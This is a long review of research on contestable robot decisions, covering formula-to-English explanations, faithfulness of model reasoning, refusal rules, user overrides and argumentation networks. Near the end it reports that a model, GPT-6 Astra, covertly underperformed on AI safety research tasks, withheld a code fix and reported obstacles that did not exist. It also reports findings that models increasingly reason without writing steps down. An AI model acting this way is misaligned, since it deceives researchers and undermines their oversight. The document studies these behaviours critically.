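always holds, because the planner had already chosen τ as the cheapest trip of all. The alternative can tie with it but can't beat it. Kasenberg and colleagues leave out the case of a better alternative because they assume that the robot acts optimally by its rules. An owner who thinks it chose badly has to dispute what went into the comparison: a rule, a priority or a fact about the shop. And a physical robot that meant to carry the watch home but dropped it would need a kind of answer that the procedure doesn't have.

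### Turning a formula into a sentence

Kasenberg and colleagues convert the robot's formulas into English in fixed steps. The rule against shoplifting starts as

G¬(leave ∧ holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x))

for every item x. The software first moves the "not" to the front, which turns "always not" into "not eventually". It then makes the action, leaving, the main verb. It attaches the robot's other states with "while" and facts about the item with "which", giving "leave the store while holding x, which I have not bought". Finally, it replaces x with "any thing", drops "eventually" because English usually implies it, and puts the "not" back. With "must" added, the robot can say, "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought."

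These steps cover only a small part of the logic. A rule can refer to only one unspecified person or thing at a time, so the robot could express "Bob must not injure anyone" but not "nobody may injure anybody".

The translation also changes one of the shop's two rules. The stored rule is to bring home as many items as possible, but in English it becomes "I must leave the store while holding everything". Kasenberg and colleagues chose the simpler wording to keep the sentences short. An owner who took it literally would think one item was no better than none, and she might dispute a rule that the robot doesn't have.

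### The 2019 study

To find out whether such answers help, Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and got usable data from 89. Each participant read five transcripts of a person questioning the robot. One group read the system's real answers. A second group read vague answers the researchers had written by hand, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules", which didn't say what the alternative was. A third group read answers with the full content but with the rules left almost as raw formulas, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

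Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, understood how it makes decisions, and trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way. The real answers scored higher than both baselines on the two ratings of understanding (p ≤ .001 in each comparison), and the type of answer accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in each. On trust, the real answers scored higher than the raw formulas (p = .004) but did not differ significantly from the vague answers (p = .060).

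Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the study confirmed their prediction that the robot's explanations would earn more trust than either baseline. The comparison with the vague answers fell short, and it is the more informative of the two. Almost any plain English should earn more trust than a raw formula, so only the vague answers test whether people trust a robot more when it gives its reason than when it just mentions having one.

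The study also provides little evidence about contestability. Participants read someone else's conversation without challenging anything themselves, and they rated their own understanding without having to use it. Someone might understand the robot's ranking of rules very well and trust the robot less as a result.

Arnold and colleagues list the system's main limits. It assumes a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, and perfect information about the shop. If the shop had halved its prices that morning without the robot's knowledge, the robot would still answer that buying both items was impossible. That answer would be faithful to the robot's reasoning but incorrect. People must also phrase their questions in very specific ways. The robot has no model of what the listener knows or why she is asking, so it answers exactly what she asks. Later systems address this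 last limit, including the one in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), which fits the level of detail to the individual.

### Uncertainty and long sequences

Researchers on robot planning have long treated explanations as answers to contrastive questions. Kasenberg and colleagues present their procedure as answering two questions from earlier work on explainable planning: why the planner did something, and why its proposal is better than something else. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, traces the need for explanation to a mismatch between the robot's plan and the plan the person expected. It describes a series of questions and answers meant to help the person understand the robot's plan. Some questions are local ("Why did you turn here?"), while others are global, about how the robot makes decisions in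 general. Helping the person understand the plan is too narrow an aim for contestability, because a person can understand a plan and still object to it.

Many robots run a *behaviour tree*, a branching structure of checks and actions that the software works through repeatedly. Unlike the shopping robot, they don't compare whole plans. One kind of branch runs its steps in order until one fails, and another tries options until one succeeds. Earlier explanation tools answered "Why are you doing this?" by naming the larger task that the current step belongs to, but they couldn't answer "Why didn't you do that?"

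Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, answer such questions by turning the robot's behaviour tree into a causal model, which maps how facts and steps affect each other. In their main example, a simulated robot runs a memory exercise in which the user repeats a sequence. Suppose the user gets it wrong, the robot ends the task, and a caregiver asks why the robot didn't repeat the sequence instead. The software changes recorded values in the model, traces the effects through to the decision, and looks for changes that would have led the robot to repeat the sequence. It might find that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower.

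The caregiver can dispute the fact ("She isn't frustrated, she's tired") or the threshold. The robot also records past states and actions, so the caregiver can trace the causes back several steps.

To test the method, Love and colleagues changed one starting value, such as the simulated user's memory, and ran the exercise until the robot behaved differently. They then asked why and checked whether the explanations included the value they had changed. They did in all 196 runs in which the behavior differed. When two language models were given the same records, the changed value appeared in 6% to 53% of their usable answers, depending on the model and the prompt.

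The perfect score depends on favourable conditions. The causal model contained the same rules as the simulated user, and nobody has such rules for a real patient's frustration. The software returned as many as 37 explanations, far more than a caregiver would want to hear. The method also assumes determinism, so Love and colleagues fixed the random noise in advance. The language models had 14 and 32 billion parameters and ran on a local machine, so their scores are little evidence of how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

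In *What Would I Do If...?*, the same researchers, Love, Andriella and Alenyà, tested explanations on people who met a real robot. They left it unsupervised for four days in the entrance hall of a university building. The robot decided whom to greet based on people's distance, their gaze, and its confidence that it had detected them properly. Some of its explanations therefore cited uncertainty, for example that it had addressed nobody in particular because it wasn't confident in its detection of Person A.

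Each of the 92 participants saw a picture of the robot's latest decision and then predicted what it would do in a slightly different scene, scoring 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one. Those given only a description of the decision averaged 0.06, and those also given the reason averaged 0.23. A third group, given the reason and a statement of what the robot would otherwise have done, averaged 0.03. Love and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have been too much to take in. The differences are small, and each person answered only one question. The result also isn't strong evidence against contrastive answers in general, because the robot chose the contrast for these participants, whereas the shop owner chooses it by asking her question.

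In *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs*, a three-page paper for the field's main conference, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2026) set out to use causal models to handle noise, uncertainty and sequences of decisions. They also want robots to explain their beliefs. This would help when people challenge a robot's facts, a kind of challenge the shopping robot handles badly. If a robot could tell the caregiver what made it rate the user's frustration at 0.8, she could dispute the evidence as well as the number.

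The third case of the Tufts procedure is harder when chance is involved, because the robot can no longer work out exactly what would have happened. Suppose a delivery robot's left-hand route fails half the time and its right-hand route succeeds 90% of the time. The robot went left and failed, and someone asks whether it would have got through on the right. The answer depends on how often both routes fail on the same day. The chance was 80% if the right-hand route fails only on days when the left-hand one does, and 100% if the two never fail on the same day. Records of how often each route works can't show which is true, because the robot never takes both routes on the same trip.

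*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) therefore calculates bounds on such probabilities instead of single values. The bounds also allow for success rates that are estimated from limited data. The method then searches for the smallest change to the robot's actions that would have achieved the desired outcome even under pessimistic assumptions. A robot using it could faithfully answer "I'd have had at least an 80% chance on the right", but not "I would have got through".

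### When a language model writes the answer

Language models are an obvious remedy for rigid phrasing, since people can question them in their own words. In one arrangement, another program controls the robot and the language model only describes what happened. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) describes a system that stores a robot's logs in a database, retrieves the entries relevant to a question, and has a language model summarise them. The questions it can answer depend on what the robot recorded. If nothing in the logs explains why the robot stopped, the model may still produce a fluent reason. In Love and colleagues' memory exercise, when the smaller model was asked for a single reason, 188 of its 190 explanations cited variables that didn't exist, such as "SequenceEffectiveness".

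In another arrangement, the model that controls the robot writes out its reasoning before the robot moves. These *vision-language-action models* take in camera images and instructions and produce both text and movements. The text may not cause the movement, though it appears to because it comes first.

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that has to put soup and butter in a basket. The robot writes that it now needs to pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks the written plans were entirely correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. To fix this, Wu and colleagues have the model propose several movements, simulate the outcome of each, and use a second model to pick the one that best matches the written plan. This improved success on new combinations of tasks by up to 15% over earlier methods.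 It could also make the robot's decisions easier to contest, because correcting the plan would be more likely to change the movement. But the method only makes the robot follow its written plan, which may still not explain why it chose the soup first.

A robot can also describe a danger correctly and then act against that description. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. In one scene, a driving model's written reasoning was to slow down for a cyclist, but its planned path sped up. Another model's reasoning was to yield, but its path steered without braking. Across four models, the reasoning and the planned path both responded properly to the hazard and agreed with each other in only 4.5% to 7.6% of cases.

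Foutter and colleagues trained a model to keep its reasoning consistent. It scored best, and they report a 1.6-fold improvement over the strongest rival, but with 66 scenes that means about five successes against three. None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, and another AI model judged the results, so the low scores are better evidence of a general weakness than of any ranking. In a separate test on about 20,000 ordinary German driving scenes, their model gave fully consistent accounts 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to predict accurate paths.

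Even a perfect consistency score wouldn't establish faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can write "the lane is blocked, so I will change lanes" and change lanes without using that text to compute the movement. Under their stricter standard, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" in the model's reasoning must make the car turn right. They consider it generally impractical to train for this directly.

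*Fast ECoT* (2025) reports a related test that interrupts a robot model's reasoning after each step, makes the model act, and measures how far that action differs from the one it takes after reasoning in full. A large difference means the action depended on the missing steps. A faster version of the model, which reasons and acts in parallel, generally did worse on this test, probably because its reasoning lagged behind its movements. A robot that reacts quickly may therefore give a reason that fits its situation a moment earlier.

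### Answering the stated reason

The most relevant test for contestability is to give a model the information it cited as missing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with language models outside robotics. The models chose between candidates, such as films, using short profiles, and then named what was missing from one they had rejected. One model rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence.

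The results were mixed. Rastogi compared the missing fact with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. With three models choosing among four options, when only one of the two insertions changed the model's decision, it was about 3.6 times as likely to be the missing fact as the irrelevant sentence. The effect didn't reach significance with three other models, or with the original three choosing among six options. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar standard to models that propose a change that would have altered their answer, counting the explanation as faithful only if the change does alter it.

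Rastogi's models were small, and larger ones may not be easier to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests leading models before their release. It reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

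One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Previously tested models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

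These tests involved no robots, and the models were told to leave things out, so the results don't show that a robot would hide its reasons. They do weaken the argument that a model must have used its written reasoning because it couldn't have reached its answer without it. Deciding whether to wait on a ramp should take far less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a capable model could decide first and write a plausible reason afterwards.

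### Why refuting an unfaithful reason changes nothing

Suppose a trained controller stops a robot on a ramp because it has learned to stop on slopes, but the attached language model says the robot is waiting for a cyclist to pass. A wheelchair user replies that the cyclist has gone. The language model can agree and apologise, but the robot stays where it is because it is still on a slope. She correctly rebutted the only reason she was given, but the decision never depended on it. She also spent the few seconds she had disputing a false reason, when she could have said that the slope was a ramp she needed to use.

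By contrast, if the shopping robot's owner shows that she has already paid for the watch, and someone enters this into the model of the shop, the robot can buy the glasses and leave with both items without breaking either rule. The planner that produced the original answer will now choose that trip.

Language models complicate this contrast, because an objection becomes part of the text that the model responds to. A robot might move after hearing about the cyclist even if the cyclist had nothing to do with its stopping. Similarly, Rastogi found that in the six-option choices, an irrelevant sentence changed the models' choices more when it appeared in the profile they had criticised than in one they hadn't mentioned. A robot that changes its decision for this kind of reason might accept a bad argument as readily as a good one. To show that a robot responds to the content of a challenge, an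 experimenter would therefore also have to try an irrelevant objection.

Love and colleagues suggest using language models to turn a person's question into a formal query, and the formal explanation back into ordinary language, while the causal model identifies the causes. This may be safer than having the language model find the reasons itself. The shopping robot's owner could ask her question in her own words, and the answer would still come from comparing the two trips. Someone would have to check the translation, though, since even the Tufts group's fixed templates turned "as many as possible" into "everything".

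## Refusing an order and listening to the reply

The shopping robot explains a trip after it is over, so its owner's objection can only affect the next one. When a robot refuses an order, it gives its reason before it acts, and a good reply can still change what it does. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes an early working demonstration at the Tufts laboratory that later produced the shopping robot. A person ordered a Nao, a humanoid robot 23 inches tall, to walk off the edge of the table it was standing on.

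### Five conditions for accepting an order

Most earlier robots that could refuse did so because they didn't know how to carry out an order or weren't able to. Briggs and Scheutz wanted one system that could also refuse on social and moral grounds. They list five conditions that an order has to meet:

- Knowledge: does the robot know how to do this?
- Capacity: is it physically able to do it now, and is it normally able to?
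- Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now?
- Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do this?
- Normative permissibility: would doing it violate any norm?

The last two are the controversial ones, because they let a robot refuse something it could easily do. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) defend them by imagining robots that lack them. One robot follows a stranger who says "Please follow me," even though the stranger has no authority over it. Another is supposed to stay in the common area of a care home but follows a resident to her room. The resident has some authority over the robot, but her request falls outside its current duties. A third, asked by a contractor for one more floor plank, rips a board off the neighbor's fence. The contractor's order was proper, but the robot chose a wrong way to carry it out.

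Later authors disagree about how much the list covers. Slavkovik and colleagues write that it ignores the possibility that an order may interfere with the robot's own schedule. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, writes that the same work does consider competing goals. Mirsky's reading is closer to the original, since the third condition is about priority and timing, but the demonstration at the table never uses that condition.

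### The rules for obligation and permission

Briggs and Scheutz wrote the social and moral conditions as logical rules. Let α be the robot, β the person giving the order, and φ what the person wants done. The central rule is

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

where ⇒ means "if the left side holds, so does the right". The robot adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to do φ and doesn't have permission not to.

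Obligations come from roles. Slightly shortened, the rule for a supervisor is

want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ)

so the robot must do what its supervisor wants, unless the task is one that only an administrator can order. A matching rule covers administrators and those reserved tasks. A stranger has neither role, so her order creates no obligation, and the robot can turn it down without finding anything wrong with it.

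Permission not to obey comes from danger. For any agent γ, including the robot itself,

hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(γ))) ⇒ unsafe(φ)

unsafe(φ) ⇒ per(α, ¬φ)

If an action might harm anyone, it counts as unsafe, and the robot has permission not to do it. In The Conversation's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say “No”*, Scheutz describes this rule as allowing the robot to refuse. In practice it bans the action, because the central rule produces no goal whenever the robot has permission to refuse. The rules have no equivalent of the shopping robot's priorities and weights, and they ignore how likely or serious the harm is, so a possible scratch on the robot's casing blocks an order just as a possible broken leg does.

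The last rule deals with edges. Let H stand for "moving forward one meter might harm me". Then

ahead(noSupport) ∧ ¬∃exception(H) ⇒ H

where ∃ means "there exists". If the robot has stored the fact that nothing supports it ahead, and it has stored no exception to H, it concludes that walking forward might harm it.

### At the edge of the table

The person begins by telling the robot to sit down and then to stand up. Each time, the robot answers "Okay" and obeys. For each order, its software runs four checks: whether the sentence is an order to the robot, whether the robot knows how to carry it out, whether the rules produce a goal, and whether the goal failed once the robot began.

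The person then says, "Walk forward." This order also passes the first three checks, because the robot hasn't yet stored anything about the edge. The robot starts its walking routine, which turns on the sonar sensors, and the readings indicate that there is nothing to stand on ahead. The software marks the goal as failed and stores the beliefs that there is no support ahead and that this is why the goal failed. The dialogue software looks up the second belief, and the robot answers, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

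The person repeats the order. This time the belief about the missing support is already in memory, so the edge rule applies. The robot concludes that walking forward might harm it, which makes the action unsafe and permits the robot not to walk. The central rule therefore produces no goal, and the walking routine never starts. When the dialogue software looks for the obstacle, it can prove that the action is unsafe, so the robot answers, "But, it is unsafe."

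Both refusals depend on the same fact, but in the first the robot reports a failed attempt, and in the second it reports a conclusion from the rules. The second is harder to dispute, because someone who came into the room after the first refusal would learn that walking was unsafe but not why. Briggs and Scheutz hand-wrote the function that selects which fact to cite, and they note that they would like a more general one.

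Then the person says, "I will catch you." The robot answers "Okay", and when the person orders it for the third time to walk forward, it does.

By promising to catch the robot, the person disputes how the edge rule applies to this case, because a robot that someone catches won't be harmed by stepping off. The person doesn't dispute the robot's statement that there is no support ahead, which is still true. They also don't appeal to their authority over the robot, which they already had when they gave the order twice without success. The reply is a challenge in the full sense, and it changes the robot's decision within seconds.

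### What the promise leaves unexplained

Briggs and Scheutz say that the edge rule allows for an exception, but they don't explain how "I will catch you" becomes one. The software would have to work out that the harm comes from falling, that catching prevents it, and that the sentence therefore bears on H. Their step-by-step account stops at the second refusal. The 2021 paper by Briggs and colleagues covers the next step, describing the promise as additional information, after which the robot no longer infers any harm. A general method for turning replies into exceptions would be a large part of what a contestable robot needs. However, a hand-written link between one sentence and one exception would have been enough for the demonstration, and neither paper rules that out.

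The exception removes the second refusal, which came from the rules. But the first refusal came from the walking routine, whose sonar check for support failed. The table hasn't changed, so the same check should fail again, and neither paper explains why it doesn't.

It is also unclear how long the exception lasts. As written, it applies to moving forward one meter, without specifying the edge, the person or the time. Unless another part of the software deletes the exception, the robot could later walk off the opposite side of the table with nobody there to catch it.

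Even if the software interprets the promise perfectly, the robot needs a reason to believe the speaker will keep it. None of the published rules checks whether the speaker is honest or standing close enough to catch a robot that weighs 9.5 pounds. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz call their robot "credulous" and acknowledge that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall.

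Accepting any promise weakens one of the arguments for letting robots refuse. Briggs and colleagues imagine someone ordering a robot off a cliff. If the order is a mistake, an objection alerts the person, and if it is malicious, the refusal protects the robot's owner. A robot that accepts any promise would still alert someone who made a mistake, but a vandal could overcome its refusal with a false promise. Scheutz gives a subtler example in The Conversation, in which a child pretends to play catch with a robot and then ducks so that the ball flies out of an open window. Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that because such trickery is possible, a robot needs sophisticated reasoning even in very simple settings.

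Ignoring every promise wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot would then stay at the edge whatever anyone told it. A better rule might depend on who would suffer if the promise were false. If someone lies about catching the robot, the owner loses a robot, and may be willing to take that risk. Trusting the promise as readily would be reckless if the robot were carrying a patient. The published rules can't make this distinction because they treat harm to the robot and harm to a person alike.

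The 2015 rules also don't allow a person to reply with a reason that outweighs the robot's. Briggs and colleagues rewrite a scene from Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot called Speedy has to fetch selenium from a dangerous part of Mercury. In their version, Speedy refuses because caustic vapors are likely to damage it. An engineer replies that the people at the base may die without the selenium, and Speedy goes. The engineer's reason outweighs the danger to the robot, whereas the earlier promise to catch the robot removed the danger. His reply would fail under the 2015 rules, because they make any possible harm enough for a refusal. Ackerman needed to make the same kind of reply from the road, since even if the robot had a good reason to stay on the ramp, she had a stronger one for it to move.

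Briggs and Scheutz present all this as a proof of concept. They also filmed the robot refusing to walk into an obstacle and refusing an order from a person who lacked the right role. They proposed next running the software on many combinations of orders and situations, then testing it with people who hadn't built it.

### Which refusals a user can overrule

The person at the table had to find a reply that the robot's rules could use. In their position paper, Slavkovik and colleagues add an override, which lets the user make the robot act when no such reply is available. In the life-cycle they sketch for a request, the machine checks whether the request is feasible, safe, compliant with norms, and efficient, in that order. If a check fails, the machine refuses and gives its reasons. The user can respond with the override, which starts a new round of deliberation. Since questioning every order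 would waste time, the machine might run these checks only when something prompts them, such as a low battery or an order that interrupts another task.

Whether an override can succeed depends on the ground for the refusal. The examples below are mostly theirs:

| Ground for refusal | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | Fetching a sandwich with an empty battery | No |
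| Unsafe for the user | Leading a blind owner into the path of a car | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | Moving an industrial arm near other workers | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | Driving a robot taxi off-road | Only in an emergency |
| Unethical or antisocial | Sending phishing emails | Yes |
| Illegal | Making a forbidden U-turn | Yes |
| Inefficient | Cleaning a spill that another robot is due to clean | Only in an emergency |

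The exchange has two channels. In the first, the machine justifies its refusal according to the ground for refusing. It gives a record of what it tried and what happened if the task is infeasible, a safety analysis if the task is unsafe, and an account of which responsibilities come first if the refusal is about efficiency. If it refuses because of a norm, it has to cite both the norm and the reasons the norm exists. In the second channel, the user proves their authority and accepts liability, and also enters a dialogue if the dispute is about a norm.

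Slavkovik and colleagues head the last column "Refutable by User", which conflates overriding a refusal with refuting the reason for it. The table-edge dialogue treats these separately. It makes sense that nobody can override a refusal based on feasibility, since an order can't charge a battery, but a user can still refute one. If the robot reports that there is no food in the kitchen, the homeowner can tell it about the bread in the garage. A supervisor shouldn't be able to order an industrial arm to move while workers are beside it, but she should be able to tell it that they went home an hour ago. Users should be able to challenge the facts behind every refusal in the table, including the refusals that nobody may override.

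Slavkovik and colleagues contradict themselves in their guide-dog example. A blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go because the light is green, but a driver is running the red light, and the robot refuses. They class this as a case where obeying would cause direct, serious harm, and conclude that the owner should have no power to command the robot. A page later they argue that users should be able to refute a refusal that protects only themselves, and their table allows this however serious the harm is.

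Their supporting example, in which a medical robot refuses a surgeon's risky approach, doesn't resolve the conflict because the person at risk is the patient, not the surgeon giving the order. One could reconcile the two passages by letting users accept moderate risks they understand, but not near-certain injury. The guide dog's owner can't see the car, so his "go" isn't consent to being hit by it. If the robot tells him about the car, he will almost certainly wait. The harder case is someone who hears the warning and still insists, for which the two passages imply opposite responses.

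The illegal U-turn comes in two versions. In one, a passenger needs to reach a hospital, the taxi refuses to make the turn, and the passenger forces it to. In the other, a passenger just wants to arrive sooner and argues that the street is empty, with no cameras or police. The taxi still refuses, because the turn is illegal whether or not anyone sees it. The table permits an override in both versions, although it reserves some other overrides for emergencies, so any difference would have to emerge in the dialogue. The lack of cameras or police has no bearing on the reason for the rule, but the empty street has some if the rule exists to prevent collisions. The need to reach a hospital is a reason of Speedy's kind, one that may outweigh the rule. Slavkovik and colleagues leave open what would end such a dialogue. This is awkward for the passenger who needs a hospital, because she has to win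 an argument, while someone overriding an efficiency refusal in an emergency only has to show authority and accept liability.

The phishing example is the most damaging to the scheme. An assistant refuses to write and send phishing emails because doing so is wrong, but the table lets the user overrule an ethical refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues require the user to understand that the machine will violate a norm and to assume liability for it, which a fraudster can easily do. The people who receive the emails have agreed to nothing. Slavkovik and colleagues use the same argument to protect workers near an industrial robot, so by their own reasoning the refusal should stand. The table would handle this better if it sorted refusals by who would bear the harm. Users could then not overrule the refusal in the phishing or industrial robot case, but a homeowner with a drinking problem, another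 of their examples, could still insist that his robot bring him a beer.

### Whether a person should always have the last word

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that people should be able to override machines because machines exist to carry out people's will and are sometimes wrong. In an interview for Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* (2016), Briggs adds that a person who insists on a dangerous order may not know about the hazard, or may be willing to take more risk than the designers are comfortable with. If the person didn't know, hearing the robot's reason should usually settle the matter. If they did know and nobody else is in danger, it is hard to see why the designers' attitude to risk should prevail.

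The case for letting users overrule a robot is particularly strong when they depend on it to get around. Mirsky describes research on a wheelchair that blends its user's steering with its own goal of safe navigation, which may mean overriding a command. Someone whose wheelchair refuses to move may be stuck if she can't overrule it, whereas a passenger whose taxi refuses a U-turn can usually get out and walk.

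By contrast, Aha and Coman (2017) argue that any team member, human or artificial, should resist actions that undermine safety or ethical behavior. Slavkovik and colleagues also acknowledge that overrides can be dangerous, since an operator might use one to protect himself in a way that harms the workers around him.

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, go further and model an assistant that always makes the final decision. In their game a leader, such as a blind person, proposes an action, and a follower, such as a guide dog, either obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader can propose something else. The leader can recognize an action that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the other actions are harmful. The leader scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores 1 for blocking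 a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one. The follower's best strategy at each step is therefore to block harmful actions and obey the rest. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that the leader will reach the goal if a safe path exists, even though the follower makes the final decision.

This holds only if the follower is always right about what is harmful, and Hornig and Mirsky accept that real AI systems make mistakes. The leader also can't correct a mistake, because the only possible response to a refusal is another proposal. The leader can't reply "I will catch you", for example, and no reply could change whether an action is harmful, because the game fixes that from the start.

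A series of correct refusals in the game can also leave someone stuck. Hornig and Mirsky define a *safety trap* as a set of situations in which no available action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the same set. Suppose a guide robot and its owner are in a station forecourt whose only exit crosses a road that is never safe. The robot is right to block every attempt to cross, but the owner never gets home. Because the follower scores a point for each harmful action it blocks, its rewards favor staying in the trap. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can avoid traps by proposing only actions that lead toward a reachable goal. That seems to require the leader to know the way, but in their game the leader can recognize only the final step.

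A robot that can do more than obey or refuse might avoid the trap earlier. Mirsky calls this *mediation*, which can mean suggesting another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command. A guide robot might detect that the next turn is safe but that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. It could propose another route before they set off, and the handler could reply that a friend is waiting at the crossing to help.

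Mirsky also wants human designers to keep "ultimate control" over what an AI system does, which is different from giving the user the final decision. In Mirsky's example, the developers of a surgical robot set the thresholds at which it takes emergency action. A surgeon who disagrees in the operating room would be facing a decision that other people made long before. Mirsky is less clear about how much control users should have. Users of the simplest assistants, such as grammar checkers, are supposed to decide whether to accept a correction, but a table in the same paper includes a checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion.

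The arguments for letting a user override the robot are convincing when the user understands the risk and is the only one who would bear it. They are weak when the harm would fall on workers, pedestrians or the recipients of a fraudulent email, even if the user accepts liability, because liability only settles who pays afterwards. Even a robot that is right to reject an override should keep listening for new facts, because its refusal may be based on a sensor error and the user may be the only one who can see that. How readily people point out such errors, and how bluntly a robot should refuse them, are separate questions for experiments.

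### Refusing without telling anyone

A machine can also fail to do what it was asked without refusing. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against mistaking behavior that merely doesn't conform for true disobedience. Briggs and colleagues advise against robots that appear to accept an improper request and then don't carry it out, partly because this may be deceptive and gives people a false picture of the robot.

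In November 2026, OpenAI described a case of this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, involving a language model, GPT-6 Astra, rather than a robot. According to a Chinese news report on the study, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI gave the model pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one task look like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Astra completed 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. Excluding the runs in which it openly refused reduced the gap only from 6 percentage points to 5. When OpenAI also excluded every run whose written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 points.

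In one case, researchers were training a model to evade monitoring. Astra reasoned that repairing a piece of code might help the experiment, so it withheld the repair and didn't tell the researchers. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it hasn't established the cause. Astra's doubts may sometimes have been reasonable. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes the AI researcher Neel Nanda's view that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

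If Astra had refused openly, the researchers could have explained that the experiment was meant to improve the monitors, or given the job to another model straight away. Instead, one project stalled for days until a researcher switched models. Astra also sometimes reported technical obstacles that didn't exist, and a researcher who believed these reports would look for a fault in the code. In the terms of Slavkovik and colleagues, such a report disguises an ethical refusal, which a user can dispute and overrule, as a refusal based on feasibility, which authority can't change.

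## Weighing a challenge on its merits

The robot at the edge of the table could take the promise "I will catch you" into account because its rules allowed for an exception. A robot on a street will hear objections that nobody prepared it for, and only some will be good. A wheelchair user may tell it that it is blocking a ramp. A bored teenager may tell it to move, then repeat the order more loudly. If neither has the authority to override the robot, it should move only for the wheelchair user, who has given it a good reason.

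A robot that ignored both of them would not be contestable. Neither would a robot that moved for both, because anyone persistent enough could then send it back onto the ramp. To tell their objections apart, the software has to store each one as a reason, connect it to the part of the decision it disputes, and work out how much it affects that decision.

### Arguments as a network

*Computational argumentation* is a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a network. Each node is an argument, which can be a claim ("this is a waiting place") or a possible decision ("stay here"). A link from one argument to another marks an attack or a support.

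In the basic version, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, arguments can only attack each other, and the software either accepts an argument or doesn't. Suppose a robot plans to stay on a ramp, a passer-by objects that people need the ramp, and someone else points out that the ramp is closed for repairs. Nothing attacks the claim about repairs, so the software accepts it and rejects the passer-by's objection. That objection was the only attack on the plan to stay, so the software accepts the plan too, even though the person who mentioned the repairs said nothing about where the robot should be.

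This version treats a doubtful sensor reading and a certain one alike. Quantitative versions therefore give each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1, called its *base score*, and most also let one argument support another. A rule then calculates each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of the arguments that attack or support it. An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score, so the software can start with those arguments and work towards the decision.

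One common rule is called DF-QuAD. It first combines an argument's attackers into a single number, A. With one attacker, A is that attacker's strength. With several attackers of strengths a₁, a₂ and so on,

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

so each extra attacker moves A closer to 1 without ever pushing it past 1. The rule combines the supporters into S in the same way. If b is the argument's base score, its final strength is

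b + (1 − b)(S − A) when S is at least A

b − b(A − S) when A is larger

Stronger support raises the argument's score part of the way from its base score to 1, and stronger attack lowers it part of the way to 0.

### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot is deciding whether to stay where it is. The decision to stay starts with a strength of 0.5, and the robot will move if the final strength is below 0.5. A claim from its map, "this is a waiting place", supports staying with strength 0.8. A claim from its camera, "stopping here narrows the sidewalk", attacks staying with strength 0.6. The support exceeds the attack by 0.2, so the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the robot stays.

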